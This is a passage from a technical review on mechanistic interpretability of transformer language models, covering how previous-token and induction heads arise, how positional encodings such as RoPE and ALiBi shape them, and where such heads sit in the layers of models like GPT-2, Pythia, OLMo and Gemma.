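Without positional encoding, a single head in Layer 0 cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* with a text that consists of a start marker followed by the same token twice. The two copies have identical keys and so get identical scores, which means neither can receive more than half of the attention. The proof covers only one head working alone. Later layers can use some information about token order, because the causal mask affects what earlier heads compute. The paper cites a proof that a model can in principle recover absolute positions this way.

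ALiBi, as models normally use it, applies a penalty that is zero at the current position and grows with distance, so position alone always favours the current token over the previous one. To attend mostly to the previous token, an ALiBi head must combine the penalty with something that lowers the score of the current position.

RoPE offers a direct solution. It rotates queries and keys in pairs of dimensions, each pair at its own speed. Barbero and colleagues set every query to the same vector $\psi$ and every key to $\psi$ rotated by one extra step. For a pair that turns $g$ radians per token, the score at distance $r$ is

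$$s(r) = \lVert \psi \rVert^2 \cos\big((r-1)\,g\big)$$

The extra step cancels the difference in position at $r = 1$, so the score peaks at the previous token. They prove that for any maximum text length, such a head can bring the share of its attention on that token arbitrarily close to 1, provided $\psi$ is long enough.

The length $\psi$ needs depends on the frequencies. With length 1 and a single frequency of 1 radian per token, the score is 1 at distance one and 0.54 at distances zero and two. It returns to 0.96 at distance seven, because six radians is almost a full turn, and reaches 0.9998 at distance 45. No other distance scores exactly 1, because a nonzero whole number of radians is never a whole number of turns, so one frequency is enough for the proof. But giving the previous token 100 times the weight of the token at distance 45 requires a squared length of about 29,000, so in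 practice a head needs several frequencies. The table adds one of half a radian per token.

| Distance | 1 radian per token | 0.5 radians per token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The slower rotation cancels the false peaks at offsets 7 and 45, but it is worse at separating the previous token from its neighbors. The head depends on its fastest frequencies for that separation.

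Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has 128 frequencies per head and mostly uses the slow ones. It makes some use of the fast ones in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer (Layer 0 here, layer 1 in the paper's tables) stand out for using them. Head 8 is a previous-token head, and Head 5 attends to its own position. To see whether the heads had learned the construction, Barbero and colleagues compared their scores with the maximum possible given the lengths of the queries and keys. Over a few tokens of text, Head 5 reached roughly 70 to 80 per cent of that maximum, but Head 8 reached only 18 to 45 per cent. They consider the resemblance striking, though it is fairly loose for Head 8. Head 8 still works well. At every token they list, the previous position scored at least ten points higher than the current one, so it received more than 20,000 times as much attention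 after the softmax.

A head can also use RoPE to combine position with content. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start of the text. The fast frequencies detect that the apostrophe is adjacent, and a very slow one produces the default attention to the start. *CRoPE* (2026) describes a similar toy task, in which the head must attend one step away for one token and two steps away for another. A single layer can solve it with RoPE but not with added position vectors. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to the form of the attention score. Added position vectors contribute separate terms to a sum, so a token's identity can't change which distance scores highest in the position terms. RoPE multiplies the content terms by a function of distance. A plain previous-token head always attends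 one step back and doesn't need this flexibility, but a head that binds only the pieces of split words might.

### Relative position in GPT-2

The clearest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, 4.11, gives the previous position about a hundred times as much attention as all other positions combined. It seems to rely on earlier heads to do this, rather than taking the learned vector for the current position and looking for the vector numbered one lower. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten makes neighbouring positions indistinguishable, yet it barely changes the head's attention pattern. But if every fifth position cannot attend to the one before it in Layers 0 to 3, head 4.11 no longer attends reliably to the previous token, even with the position vectors intact.

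The head depends on relative position information that earlier layers compute. Some early heads spread their attention over all preceding tokens, which adds a new position signal to the residual stream. Giving the model the same token 1,024 times isolates this signal, because only position varies. The new signal lies in nearly the same directions as the original position vectors but has a different shape.

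Heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 use this signal to give later positions higher scores, and the causal mask removes everything after the current position. These heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous position scores highest. If scores rise by $s$ per token and the current position gets no attention, the previous position gets a share of $1 - e^{-s}$, the same formula as in the construction of Wang and colleagues. Head 3.3 gives the previous position about two thirds of its attention, which corresponds to a rise of 1.1 per token. Head 4.11 gives it 99 per cent, which would require a rise of 4.6.

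Head 4.11's scores peak exactly at the previous position without a steeper slope, apparently because it combines the rougher signals of at least six earlier heads. Averaging the newer position signal in groups of ten just before Layer 2 badly disrupts head 2.2, but doing the same just before Layer 4 has little effect on 4.11. Combining earlier signals also explains why 4.11 has trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row, since the early heads avoid a previous token that matches the current one.

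Some local attention in GPT-2 appears before Layer 4. Kamoda and colleagues identified three local heads in Layer 0, and averaging the original position vectors matters for two of them, heads 0.4 and 0.7. But precise, general-purpose local attention that ignores content takes several layers.

### Candidate reasons for shallow copying

The table sets out five possible reasons why copying happens early, with the evidence that each one would lead us to expect.

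| Possible reason | Status | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Later matching depends on the copy | Proved for one-layer models below a certain size | A copying head in some layer before each induction head that relies on token binding |
| Token identity is cleanest near the input | Conjecture | Deep heads that attend one step back move more context and less of the neighbour's identity |
| Relative encodings make sharp local attention available at once | Proved for RoPE; the delay under learned positions is conjecture | Earlier copying with RoPE than with learned positions, and no general previous-token head in Layer 0 without an encoding |
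| An early result serves all later layers | Conjecture | Many later layers read the copy, and making a model deeper does not move the copying much deeper |
| Training concentrates positional work in a shallow head | Proved for RoPE under idealized assumptions | Removing one early head does most of the damage |

The claim that matching depends on an earlier copy has the best support, from the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described and the bound that Sanford and colleagues proved. But it only requires the copy to happen in an earlier layer than the match. A 32-layer model could copy in Layer 20 and match in Layer 21 without contradicting any of the theorems. Depth starts to matter if the model has more to do after matching. Sanford and colleagues cite a result that the number of layers needed to chain $k$ lookups grows with $\log k$, if a conjecture about parallel computation holds. A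 model that copied in Layer 20 would have few layers left for such chains.

Busigin and Pinter call the rebuilding of words a prerequisite for coherent processing later on. This is one version of the argument that an early result serves all later layers, since every later layer can read what a head writes in Layer 1. Early copying is therefore useful, but that doesn't show that training places it early for this reason.

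A token's vector is little more than its embedding at the input and gathers context with depth. The argument from clean token identity is that this makes a neighbour easier to identify in early layers. Busigin and Pinter offer indirect support. At the depth where models assemble words, the vector of a split word in running text still resembles that of the same word on its own, but the two diverge in later layers. However, the residual stream can preserve the original embedding alongside the added context, and a deep head with suitable weights could still read it. The argument therefore needs evidence that the embedding becomes harder to read with depth.

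Busigin and Pinter used relative encodings to explain why their RoPE models assembled words in fewer layers than their models with learned positions. They suggest that a RoPE head can attend sharply to the previous piece straight away, whereas a model with learned positions must first recover relative position. They describe this as untested. The theorem of Barbero and colleagues supports the claim about RoPE, and GPT-2's head 4.11 is a good example of the delay with learned positions. But learned positions don't make the delay necessary. The two-layer construction of Hampe and colleagues uses added position vectors, and its first layer already copies each key to the next position. If trained models take longer, either training doesn't find such a solution or other information in the residual stream makes it unreliable. A relative encoding also isn't enough by itself, since an ALiBi head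 still has to suppress attention to its own position. And a RoPE head can attend just as sharply in Layer 20 as in Layer 0, so relative encodings explain why copying can start early but not why it would stop.

Gu and colleagues studied training, using six-layer models that learned to classify the distance between two marked words. With RoPE, one head in the first layer did nearly all the positional work, and removing it cut accuracy by about 60 per cent. They argue that a small advantage for one head grows exponentially as the learning signal passes back from the output towards the first layer. Their proof assumes, among other things, that a usable learning signal already exists. The model without position encoding did not show the pattern, but it also failed to learn the task, with accuracy under 4 per cent, so the comparison is not very informative. When they added absolute position vectors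 to the RoPE model's input, the concentration disappeared from the first layer and reappeared in deeper ones. Measuring the distance between two marked words is a different task from copying a neighbour, and no one has yet shown that the same dynamics govern both.

Models without a position encoding could help to separate these reasons. No single head in their Layer 0 can reliably attend to the previous position, so copying has to start later. If it were then concentrated in the next layer or two, that would suggest that finishing early has some advantage. If it were spread across the model's layers, the early copying in RoPE models would probably be due more to how easily their first layers can attend to a neighbouring token.

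## How the copying heads form in training

Induction heads form abruptly and early in the training of language models. Olsson and colleagues analysed training snapshots of 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, that is 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

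In the same window, the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Before the window, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. The difference stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such sudden improvement.

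The opening of the first Harry Potter book illustrates the change. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens and occurs several times, and during the window the models became much better at predicting the last token, "leys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before and the models now predicted the same continuation.

Olsson and colleagues rate the strength of their evidence that induction heads cause models to use context better. They call it strong and causal for small attention-only models, where removing these heads removes almost all of the benefit from context. For small models with MLPs, they call the evidence that induction heads provide most of the benefit only medium, because removing a head also disturbs whatever the MLPs do with its output. They removed no heads from the large models, so the evidence there is mainly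 correlational, and some training runs have only 15 snapshots. Induction heads and the better use of context may also share a cause, since the period in training when induction heads form may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, with induction as only one of the results.

### Giving a single layer the previous token's key

A change to the architecture tests the link more directly. In what Olsson and colleagues call the "smeared key" model, each head $h$ has one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1, and the head mixes each key with the key before it:

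$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

In the Dursley example, the key at the first "ley" now contains part of the key for "urs", so a query from the second "urs" can match it without an earlier layer. The head does best when a token's own share of the mixed key is near 0. If that share were one half, the first "urs" and the first "ley" would match the query equally well.

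With smeared keys, one-layer models learned to use context, and models with two or more layers learned it earlier than they did without smearing. Sanford and colleagues' bound on one-layer models doesn't rule out the one-layer result, because it assumes that a key depends only on its own token and position. That deeper models learned earlier suggests that learning the copy takes up part of the time before the abrupt change. But the effect was smaller in large models, and Olsson and colleagues consider the experiment weak evidence for models of that size.

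Smearing affects only the keys. It gives induction heads what they need for matching, but the residual stream at "ley" still contains nothing about "urs", so no vector there represents the pair. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a model also needs such a vector to rebuild split words.

### The copying head forms last

Two studies of small models found that the parts of the induction circuit form in the reverse of the order in which they run. The output step, which turns the attended token into a prediction, forms first, followed by the matching head and then the copying head.

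Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained two-layer models on artificial text with a vocabulary of 65 characters. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, but each sequence also had a few "trigger" characters. Each trigger was always followed by the same character within a sequence, and that character was chosen anew for each sequence. For example, "a" might always come before "b" in one sequence and before "k" in the next. A model can learn the Shakespeare frequencies during training, but it has to find the trigger pairs in the context. With one attention head per layer, a two-layer model predicted the characters after repeated triggers with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

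To follow the learning of each part, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They froze the embeddings and several matrices at random values, and treated each remaining matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^T, \qquad v_j^T W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$$

The second formula holds because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the other pairs contribute almost nothing. In this description, a previous-token head is a matrix that stores one pair for each position, linking the vector for position $t$ to the vector for position $t-1$. Bietti and colleagues could check how many of the desired pairs a matrix had stored at any point in training.

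When all parts were trained together, the model learned the general character frequencies first and induction more slowly. Freezing parts of the model for the first 300 steps showed that neither attention layer learned anything until the output matrix had learned its pairs, and that the second layer's matching was easier to learn before the first layer's copying than after it. A proof for a simplified setting shows that three gradient steps are enough to learn the circuit if they update the output matrix, then the second layer's matching, then the first layer's copying.

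Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the same order on a different task. Their model has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. It receives $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must return that item's label. They prove that if the weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, only 19 independent quantities in the weights change during training, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these accounted for the induction head, one for each part of the circuit. Training only those three gave nearly the same learning curve, with slightly faster learning.

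At first, both heads spread their attention evenly, so the second head returns an average of everything in the context. This average includes the correct label, which gives the output step enough signal to start learning before either head has learned where to attend.

The matching head can learn next because the causal mask already binds tokens weakly. Suppose the first item is at position 1 and the labels are at positions 2, 4 and 6. With even attention, that item makes up half of the average at position 2, a quarter at position 4 and a sixth at position 6. Its own label therefore contains more of it than the other labels do, and the matching head can use this difference. Once matching works, the first head gets a strong training signal to look exactly one step back and learns quickly.

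Muşat and colleagues prove this order for the three-quantity model under idealized conditions, including perpendicular input vectors. They also show that the output step takes time proportional to $N$, while the full circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

Both results suggest that the copying head forms because a later layer can already use the copy. Like the theorems on depth, however, they don't explain why that head would form in the lowest layers of a deep network.

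The position encoding affects how well the copying head learns. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, the head learned to look one step back much faster from the first 64 positions than from later ones, because triggers usually first appear early in a sequence and later positions provide little signal. Wang and Sato (2025) point out in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that, even apart from this effect, the strength of the learned link at position $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. A simple relative encoding uses the same vector for "one step back" at every position, so every position contributes to the same link and the head works equally well late in the text.

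This gives a second possible reason why models with relative encodings copy earlier, besides the ease of attending sharply to a neighbour. In Wang and Sato's setting, however, the head with relative encoding linked "one step back" to the particular tokens it had seen in training and failed on new ones. Wang and Sato also construct a model with no position encoding that performs induction in three layers, one more than the usual minimum. This is consistent with the proof that a single head in Layer 0 of such a model can't reliably find the previous token.

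### Why the change is sudden

If the parts form one after another, it may seem odd that the behaviour appears all at once. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain this by the way the parts multiply. In a simplified version of their toy model, the output is a product $abc$ that should equal 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

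$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are small. The product $abc$ needs about 8 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, but only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the plateau disappears and $a$ rises quickly from the start. A previous-token head whose output no later head uses is like $a$ when $b$ and $c$ are small, because improving it hardly changes the loss.

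One experiment trained a two-layer attention-only model on images of handwritten characters. In each sequence, the model saw two characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels shown, and its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a while. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

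To test which steps of the computation caused the delay, Singh and colleagues "clamped" some of them, fixing their results at the ideal values from the start of training while the model learned the rest. Fixing a Layer 0 head's attention on the previous token made little difference, so finding that token wasn't the main obstacle in this task. When they also supplied the copied content, the sudden drop in loss came after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. But this clamp also kept the copied content separate from the token's own embedding, so some of the gain may come from that separation. When they fixed the whole matching process, the plateau disappeared and the model smoothly learned to copy labels to the output.

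The trained model had more copying heads than it needed. Three heads in Layer 0 (Layer 1 in the paper's numbering) attended to the previous token. Any one of them could raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, and the connections between copying heads and induction heads were many-to-many. The induction heads were redundant too. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent, and the model still reached 98 per cent accuracy when that was the only head kept in the layer. A model with a single second-layer head could also learn the task from scratch, but it took longer.

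Extra heads seem to speed up learning even when the finished model does not need them. Removing one previous-token head may therefore do little damage, even in a model that relies heavily on copying.

### From two layers to many

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) replaces tokens with random vectors. The input is a series of these vectors, followed by a query that resembles one of them, whose position is unknown. The model must output a transformed version of the vector that comes after the match. No vector in the series predicts any other, so there is nothing to memorize. All the vectors come from the same distribution, so the model can find the match only by comparing vectors with the query.

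A two-layer version of the Llama 3 architecture with nine heads per layer learned the task on sequences of eight vectors plus the query within a few hundred steps. At step 120, no head scored well as a previous-token head or an induction head. By step 200, after the loss had dropped, heads in Layer 0 attended to the previous position and heads in Layer 1 did the matching. The previous-token and induction scores rose together. This need not contradict the order that Muşat and colleagues proved, since in their account the copying head forms soon after the matching head works.

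The circuit learned on random vectors also worked on handwritten characters. When Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers and retrained only the input and output embeddings on the characters, the model reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed.

Bietti and colleagues, Muşat and colleagues and Singh and colleagues all studied two-layer models, which can't show whether copying heads prefer the shallow layers of a deep network. Gonon and colleagues also trained models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, and these formed both copying and induction heads as the loss dropped. The copying heads always came before the induction heads, as the circuit requires. But for the deeper models they report only the highest score of any head in the network, which shows that a copying head formed but not in which layer. Testing the preference in a 32-layer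 model on this task would take little compute. If copying heads formed at many depths in different runs, the task's need for matching would not be enough to explain shallow copying in language models.

These tasks also leave out most of what makes the previous token useful in real text. In all four, a model needs to copy the previous token only so that a later head can match on it. The frequencies in the artificial Shakespeare text depend on one character at a time, so knowing the character before the current one gives no other help. In English, the word after "York" depends partly on whether "New" came before it, and a word split into pieces is hard to interpret from its last piece alone. Token binding is therefore useful to a language model even before it has any induction heads, so the order found in the synthetic tasks may not carry over. The tasks also don't require a model to combine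 three or more tokens in one vector.

### Evidence from language-model training

Experiments on ordinary text are harder to control, but researchers can change the training data and see which heads change. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* with four small Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Pythia's developers published the training data and its order, so others can repeat the training with small changes.

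The method estimates how much each training example $z$ helps a chosen head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

$\theta$ denotes the head's parameters, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $f$ measures how well the head performs. The two gradients show how training on the example would change the parameters and which changes would improve the head. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive value means the example should strengthen the head.

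Chen and colleagues then retrained the models. Removing the most helpful examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, made the targeted heads form later, and repeating those examples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. The results held for both previous-token heads and induction heads.

The examples that most helped induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX markup, database entries, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Artificial examples built on the same patterns raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent. The models' use of context also increased and decreased along with the strength of their induction heads. This adds support for a causal link between the two, which Olsson and colleagues could establish only for small models. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common factor could still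 explain both changes.

The heads did not depend on any small set of training examples. They eventually reached similar scores with or without the most helpful ones, and induction scores kept rising even when the model did not learn from 95 per cent of the examples in a stretch of training. Useful examples were also spread evenly over the data, with no cluster just before the sudden change. This fits the explanation that the parts multiply together, so steady learning can produce a sudden result.

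The formula covers only a head's own parameters, so it gives limited information about the copying. A training example might help an induction head by first improving the previous-token head that feeds it, and the method can't separate the two effects.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tests this dependence in a model that had a short first stage of training on natural language. Removing both of its previous-token heads lowered the score of an induction head in Layer 5 from 0.70 to 0.01. Transplanting the whole circuit, including the previous-token heads and the Layer 0 components that feed it, into an untrained model gave about 80 per cent of the benefit of the first stage after 30 million words of further training. Models that had gone through the first stage had 45 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than new models after 10 million words, but only 1 per cent lower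 after 300 million.

The most direct evidence on depth comes from a network that gained layers during training. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) started with a four-layer model and repeatedly duplicated a block of four layers from the middle until it had 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. After each duplication, the copies trained independently.

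The twelve strongest induction heads in the finished model all came from four heads in the original network. Ten of them came from two heads in Layer 2 that were already strong before the first duplication. The descendants were spaced at multiples of four layers, from early in the network to much later. A 36-layer model trained at full depth from the start had no such pattern. An induction head's position therefore depends on both what the head does and how the network was built.

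Kapl and colleagues tracked induction heads but not the previous-token heads that may supply their input. The first duplication doubled a four-layer network, so it must have duplicated every head. Duplicates of any previous-token heads in Layers 0 and 1 would have started out in Layers 4 and 5. If these duplicates kept attending to the previous token, the finished model would copy adjacent tokens at several depths. If they learned a different function while the originals kept copying, that would be good evidence that training itself favours copying in early layers.

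## Where the copying heads sit in trained models

To see whether ordinary training puts copying heads in the early layers, researchers run a finished model on text, measure where every head attends, and note the layers of the heads that stand out. Most of this work relies on two scores. The previous-token score is a head's average attention to the position one step back. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

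$$P = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

The prefix-matching score measures induction. It uses a text of $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again, and averages the attention from each token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n}^{2n-1} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

Here is the calculation for two invented heads on the text A B C A B C.

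| Position | Token | Previous-token head: attention one step back | Induction head: attention to the token after the earlier match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | no earlier position | no match |
| 1 | B | 0.98 | no match |
| 2 | C | 0.94 | no match |
| 3 | A | 0.90 | 0.70 (to B at position 1) |
| 4 | B | 0.96 | 0.80 (to C at position 2) |
| 5 | C | 0.92 | 0.60 (to A at position 3) |
| Average | | 0.94 | 0.70 |

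In a text this short, the token after the earlier match is always two steps back, so a head that always attended two steps back would get a perfect prefix-matching score without matching anything. This coincidence is unlikely in longer sequences. *What Survives the Reset* uses 128 random tokens, so the head would have to attend exactly 127 steps back. An untrained model scores about 0.006 on this test. The paper's cutoff is a score above 0.5 for a previous-token head and above 0.3 for an induction head.

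*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) instead divides a head's attention to the target position by its average attention to the other positions, and requires a ratio of 100 for previous-token heads and 50 for induction heads. (The printed formula uses a fixed baseline in place of that average, which could not produce the ratios in the paper's tables.) In a 256-token text, a ratio of 100 means that the head gives the target about 28 per cent of its attention, well below the 0.5 cutoff. A ratio of 10,000 means about 98 per cent, so even a ratio of 100 million represents little more attention to the target.

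### What the scores leave out

Both scores use only attention weights, so they don't measure what a head writes or whether a later layer reads it. They also vary with the choice of text.

Repeated random text mostly tests long matches. In the example, the second A matches on one token, the second B on two and the second C on three. With 128 tokens, every position in the repeat except the first has a match of at least two tokens, whereas ordinary prose has many single-token matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, a token that followed a two-token match drew more than twice the attention of one that followed a single-token match, and three-token matches drew still more. Classic single-token attention made up less than 2 per cent of the total on prose. A head with a high prefix-matching score may therefore do little induction on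 ordinary prose.

The prefix-matching score also misses heads that match on something other than the token itself. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for inspecting attention heads and use it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". It matches on the vowel sound and then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads appeared at every depth in this model, with literal matching more common in early layers and looser matching more common in later ones.

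The previous-token score can also miss heads that attend one step back only within split words, which matters more for token binding. Suppose one token in ten continues a split word, and a head puts 90 per cent of its attention one step back for those tokens and none for the rest. Its average score is 0.09, far below any usual cutoff, even though it does what detokenization needs. It might score even lower on random tokens, which rarely form words.

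### Layers and relative depth

Xu ran the same test on six language models, so the results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. In the table, relative depth runs from 0 per cent for a model's first layer to 100 per cent for its last. OLMo and OLMoE are open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE has 64 alternative MLPs in each layer and sends each token through eight of them.

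| Model | Layers | Strongest previous-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | Layer 6 (55%) | Layers 7 and 8 (64–73%) |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | Layer 3 (27%) | Layers 5 and 8 (45–73%) |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | Layer 5 (22%) | Eleven heads, including some in Layers 7, 8 and 11 (30–48%) |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | Layer 3 (20%) | Layers 4 and 7 (27–47%) |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | Layer 11 (73%) | Layers 2, 4 and 12 (13–80%) |
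| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | Layer 8 (53%) | Layers 5, 7, 9 and 12 (33–80%) |

The strongest previous-token head is in the first third of the network in the three Pythia models and past the middle in the other three. But each of the 1B-class models has eight or nine heads above the cutoff, and Xu reports that these are mostly in Layers 0 to 3. OLMo 1B fits this well, since its next three strongest heads are in Layers 0 and 1. OLMoE fits less well, because three of its four strongest heads are in Layers 6 and 8.

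The Layer 11 copying head in OLMo 1B can't supply the induction heads in Layers 2 and 4 because they run before it. Any copy they use must come from a layer before theirs. The induction head in Layer 12 could read the Layer 11 copy, though Xu didn't test that link. If it does, the model copies adjacent tokens at more than one depth because it performs induction at more than one depth.

Copying heads are even more spread out in two 24-layer models for which Yamagiwa and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring heads of each type. In BLOOM-560M, the previous-token heads range from Layer 4 to Layer 17 (17 to 74 per cent of the depth) and the induction heads from Layer 7 to Layer 18. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the previous-token heads range from Layer 0 to Layer 20 (0 to 87 per cent) and the induction heads from Layer 9 to Layer 16. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which favours the current position over the previous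 one, and Qwen2 uses RoPE. BLOOM's previous-token heads start later, as the theory predicts, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Induction heads also occur late in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The strongest has a score of 0.94 and is in Layer 15, 60 per cent of the way through the model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists others in Layers 4, 17 and 22. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues examined an 18-layer model whose clearest induction heads were in Layers 4 and 10. Later ablation experiments also show induction heads spread through the depth of the network.

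### A model with compressed keys and values

The two kinds of head separate most clearly in a model with multi-head latent attention, a design introduced in DeepSeek-V2. Each layer compresses the information about a token into one short vector, so the model stores much less for each token as it generates text. All heads compute their values and the content part of their keys from this vector. The position part of the keys uses RoPE and bypasses the compression.

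S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained such a model with 114 million parameters and classified all 192 heads in its 24 layers. They place the previous-token heads in Layers 1 to 5 (4 to 22 per cent of the depth) and all five induction heads in Layer 12 (52 per cent). But one of the three strongest previous-token heads they list, with a score of 0.953, is in Layer 10. The induction heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25. These scores were measured on children's stories rather than repeated random text, so the 0.3 cutoff doesn't apply to them directly.

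They suggest that sharing one compressed vector pushes the induction heads into a single layer. They acknowledge that this is a guess, since they trained only one model and had no ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison. Xu's GPT-2-style model is also evidence against it, since it has ordinary attention and four of its five induction heads are in Layer 8.

The same study provides evidence that, in its architecture, a neighbour's identity is clearly easier to copy in early layers. A simple classifier tried to recover each token from the compressed vector and from the full residual stream. At Layer 0, its accuracy on the compressed vector was 94 per cent of its accuracy on the stream. This fell to 35 per cent by Layer 20, then rose to 84 per cent in the last layer. Heads near the end therefore have much less of the token's identity to copy. The advantage of copying early may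 not carry over to ordinary attention, where heads read the residual stream directly, because the classifier still recovered the token from the stream 96.5 per cent of the time at Layer 12.

### How much one model's layer numbers mean

Nearly all these figures come from a single training run per model, and the heads' positions vary between runs. *What Survives the Reset* describes three runs of a 12-layer model that started from the same random weights but differed in their embeddings, tokenizer and data order. Ten heads qualified as previous-token heads in at least one run, but none qualified in all three. No head qualified as an induction head in more than one run. The paper compares individual heads, so each type of head may still have appeared in the same layers across runs.

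In a related experiment, Xu trained an 8-layer model six times on simple stories that sometimes contained a code word for the model to repeat later. The heads that stood out for this task were all in Layer 0 in one run and in Layers 5 to 7 in the other five. At least one of those five models also used Layer 0 heads for the task. These heads fetch a word from far back, so the result doesn't apply directly to previous-token heads, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the exact layer in any one model.

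Several models have their first strong copying head in Layer 1 rather than Layer 0, which may be because the head depends on the output of Layer 0's MLP. A RoPE head can attend one step back regardless of content if its query and key are the same at every position. In the English-trained model from *What Survives the Reset*, the Layer 0 MLP writes a nearly constant vector at every position, and the previous-token head 1.8 uses that vector for both its query and its key. Setting the MLP's output to zero cut the head's score from 0.99 to 0.03, while replacing the output with its average kept the score at 1.00, so the head needs only the constant part. A Layer 0 head runs before this MLP and would have to use something constant in the embeddings instead. Heads in OLMo, OLMoE and Gemma 7B show that this is possible.

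### Local attention and the "stages of inference"

The idea that early layers combine neighbouring tokens is older than most of these counts. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models work in four stages:

1. Detokenization combines nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up more abstract information about them.
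3. Prediction ensembling turns that information into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening removes what would blur the final choice.

In a test of the first stage, attention was more local in the early layers, as measured by the share of attention that each layer gives to the previous five tokens. Attention output was also larger, relative to MLP output, in the first few layers than in later layers.

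Attention to the first token may explain part of this decline. Many heads put most of their weight there, apparently as a default when there is nothing to retrieve. Xu found such heads in every larger model tested, making up 54 per cent of heads in Pythia 1B and 78 per cent in OLMo 1B, but never in Layers 0 or 1. A head that gives the first token 80 per cent of its attention can give the last five tokens at most 20 per cent. The share of local attention would then fall after Layer 1 even if later heads divided the rest of their attention just as locally. Measuring local attention with the first token excluded would show how much of the decline remains.

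Lad and colleagues also deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones. Most of these changes preserved 72 to 95 per cent of the model's original accuracy, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic. That result is weak evidence for token binding. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. A model would fail without that layer whether or not it needed information from neighbouring tokens.

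A head in Layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B (6 per cent of the depth) provides more direct evidence. At the last token of a four-token word, this head attends most strongly to the first token, three steps back. It did not do this in text without such a word. A previous-token score would not identify this head, even though the head carries information directly from the start of the word to the end.

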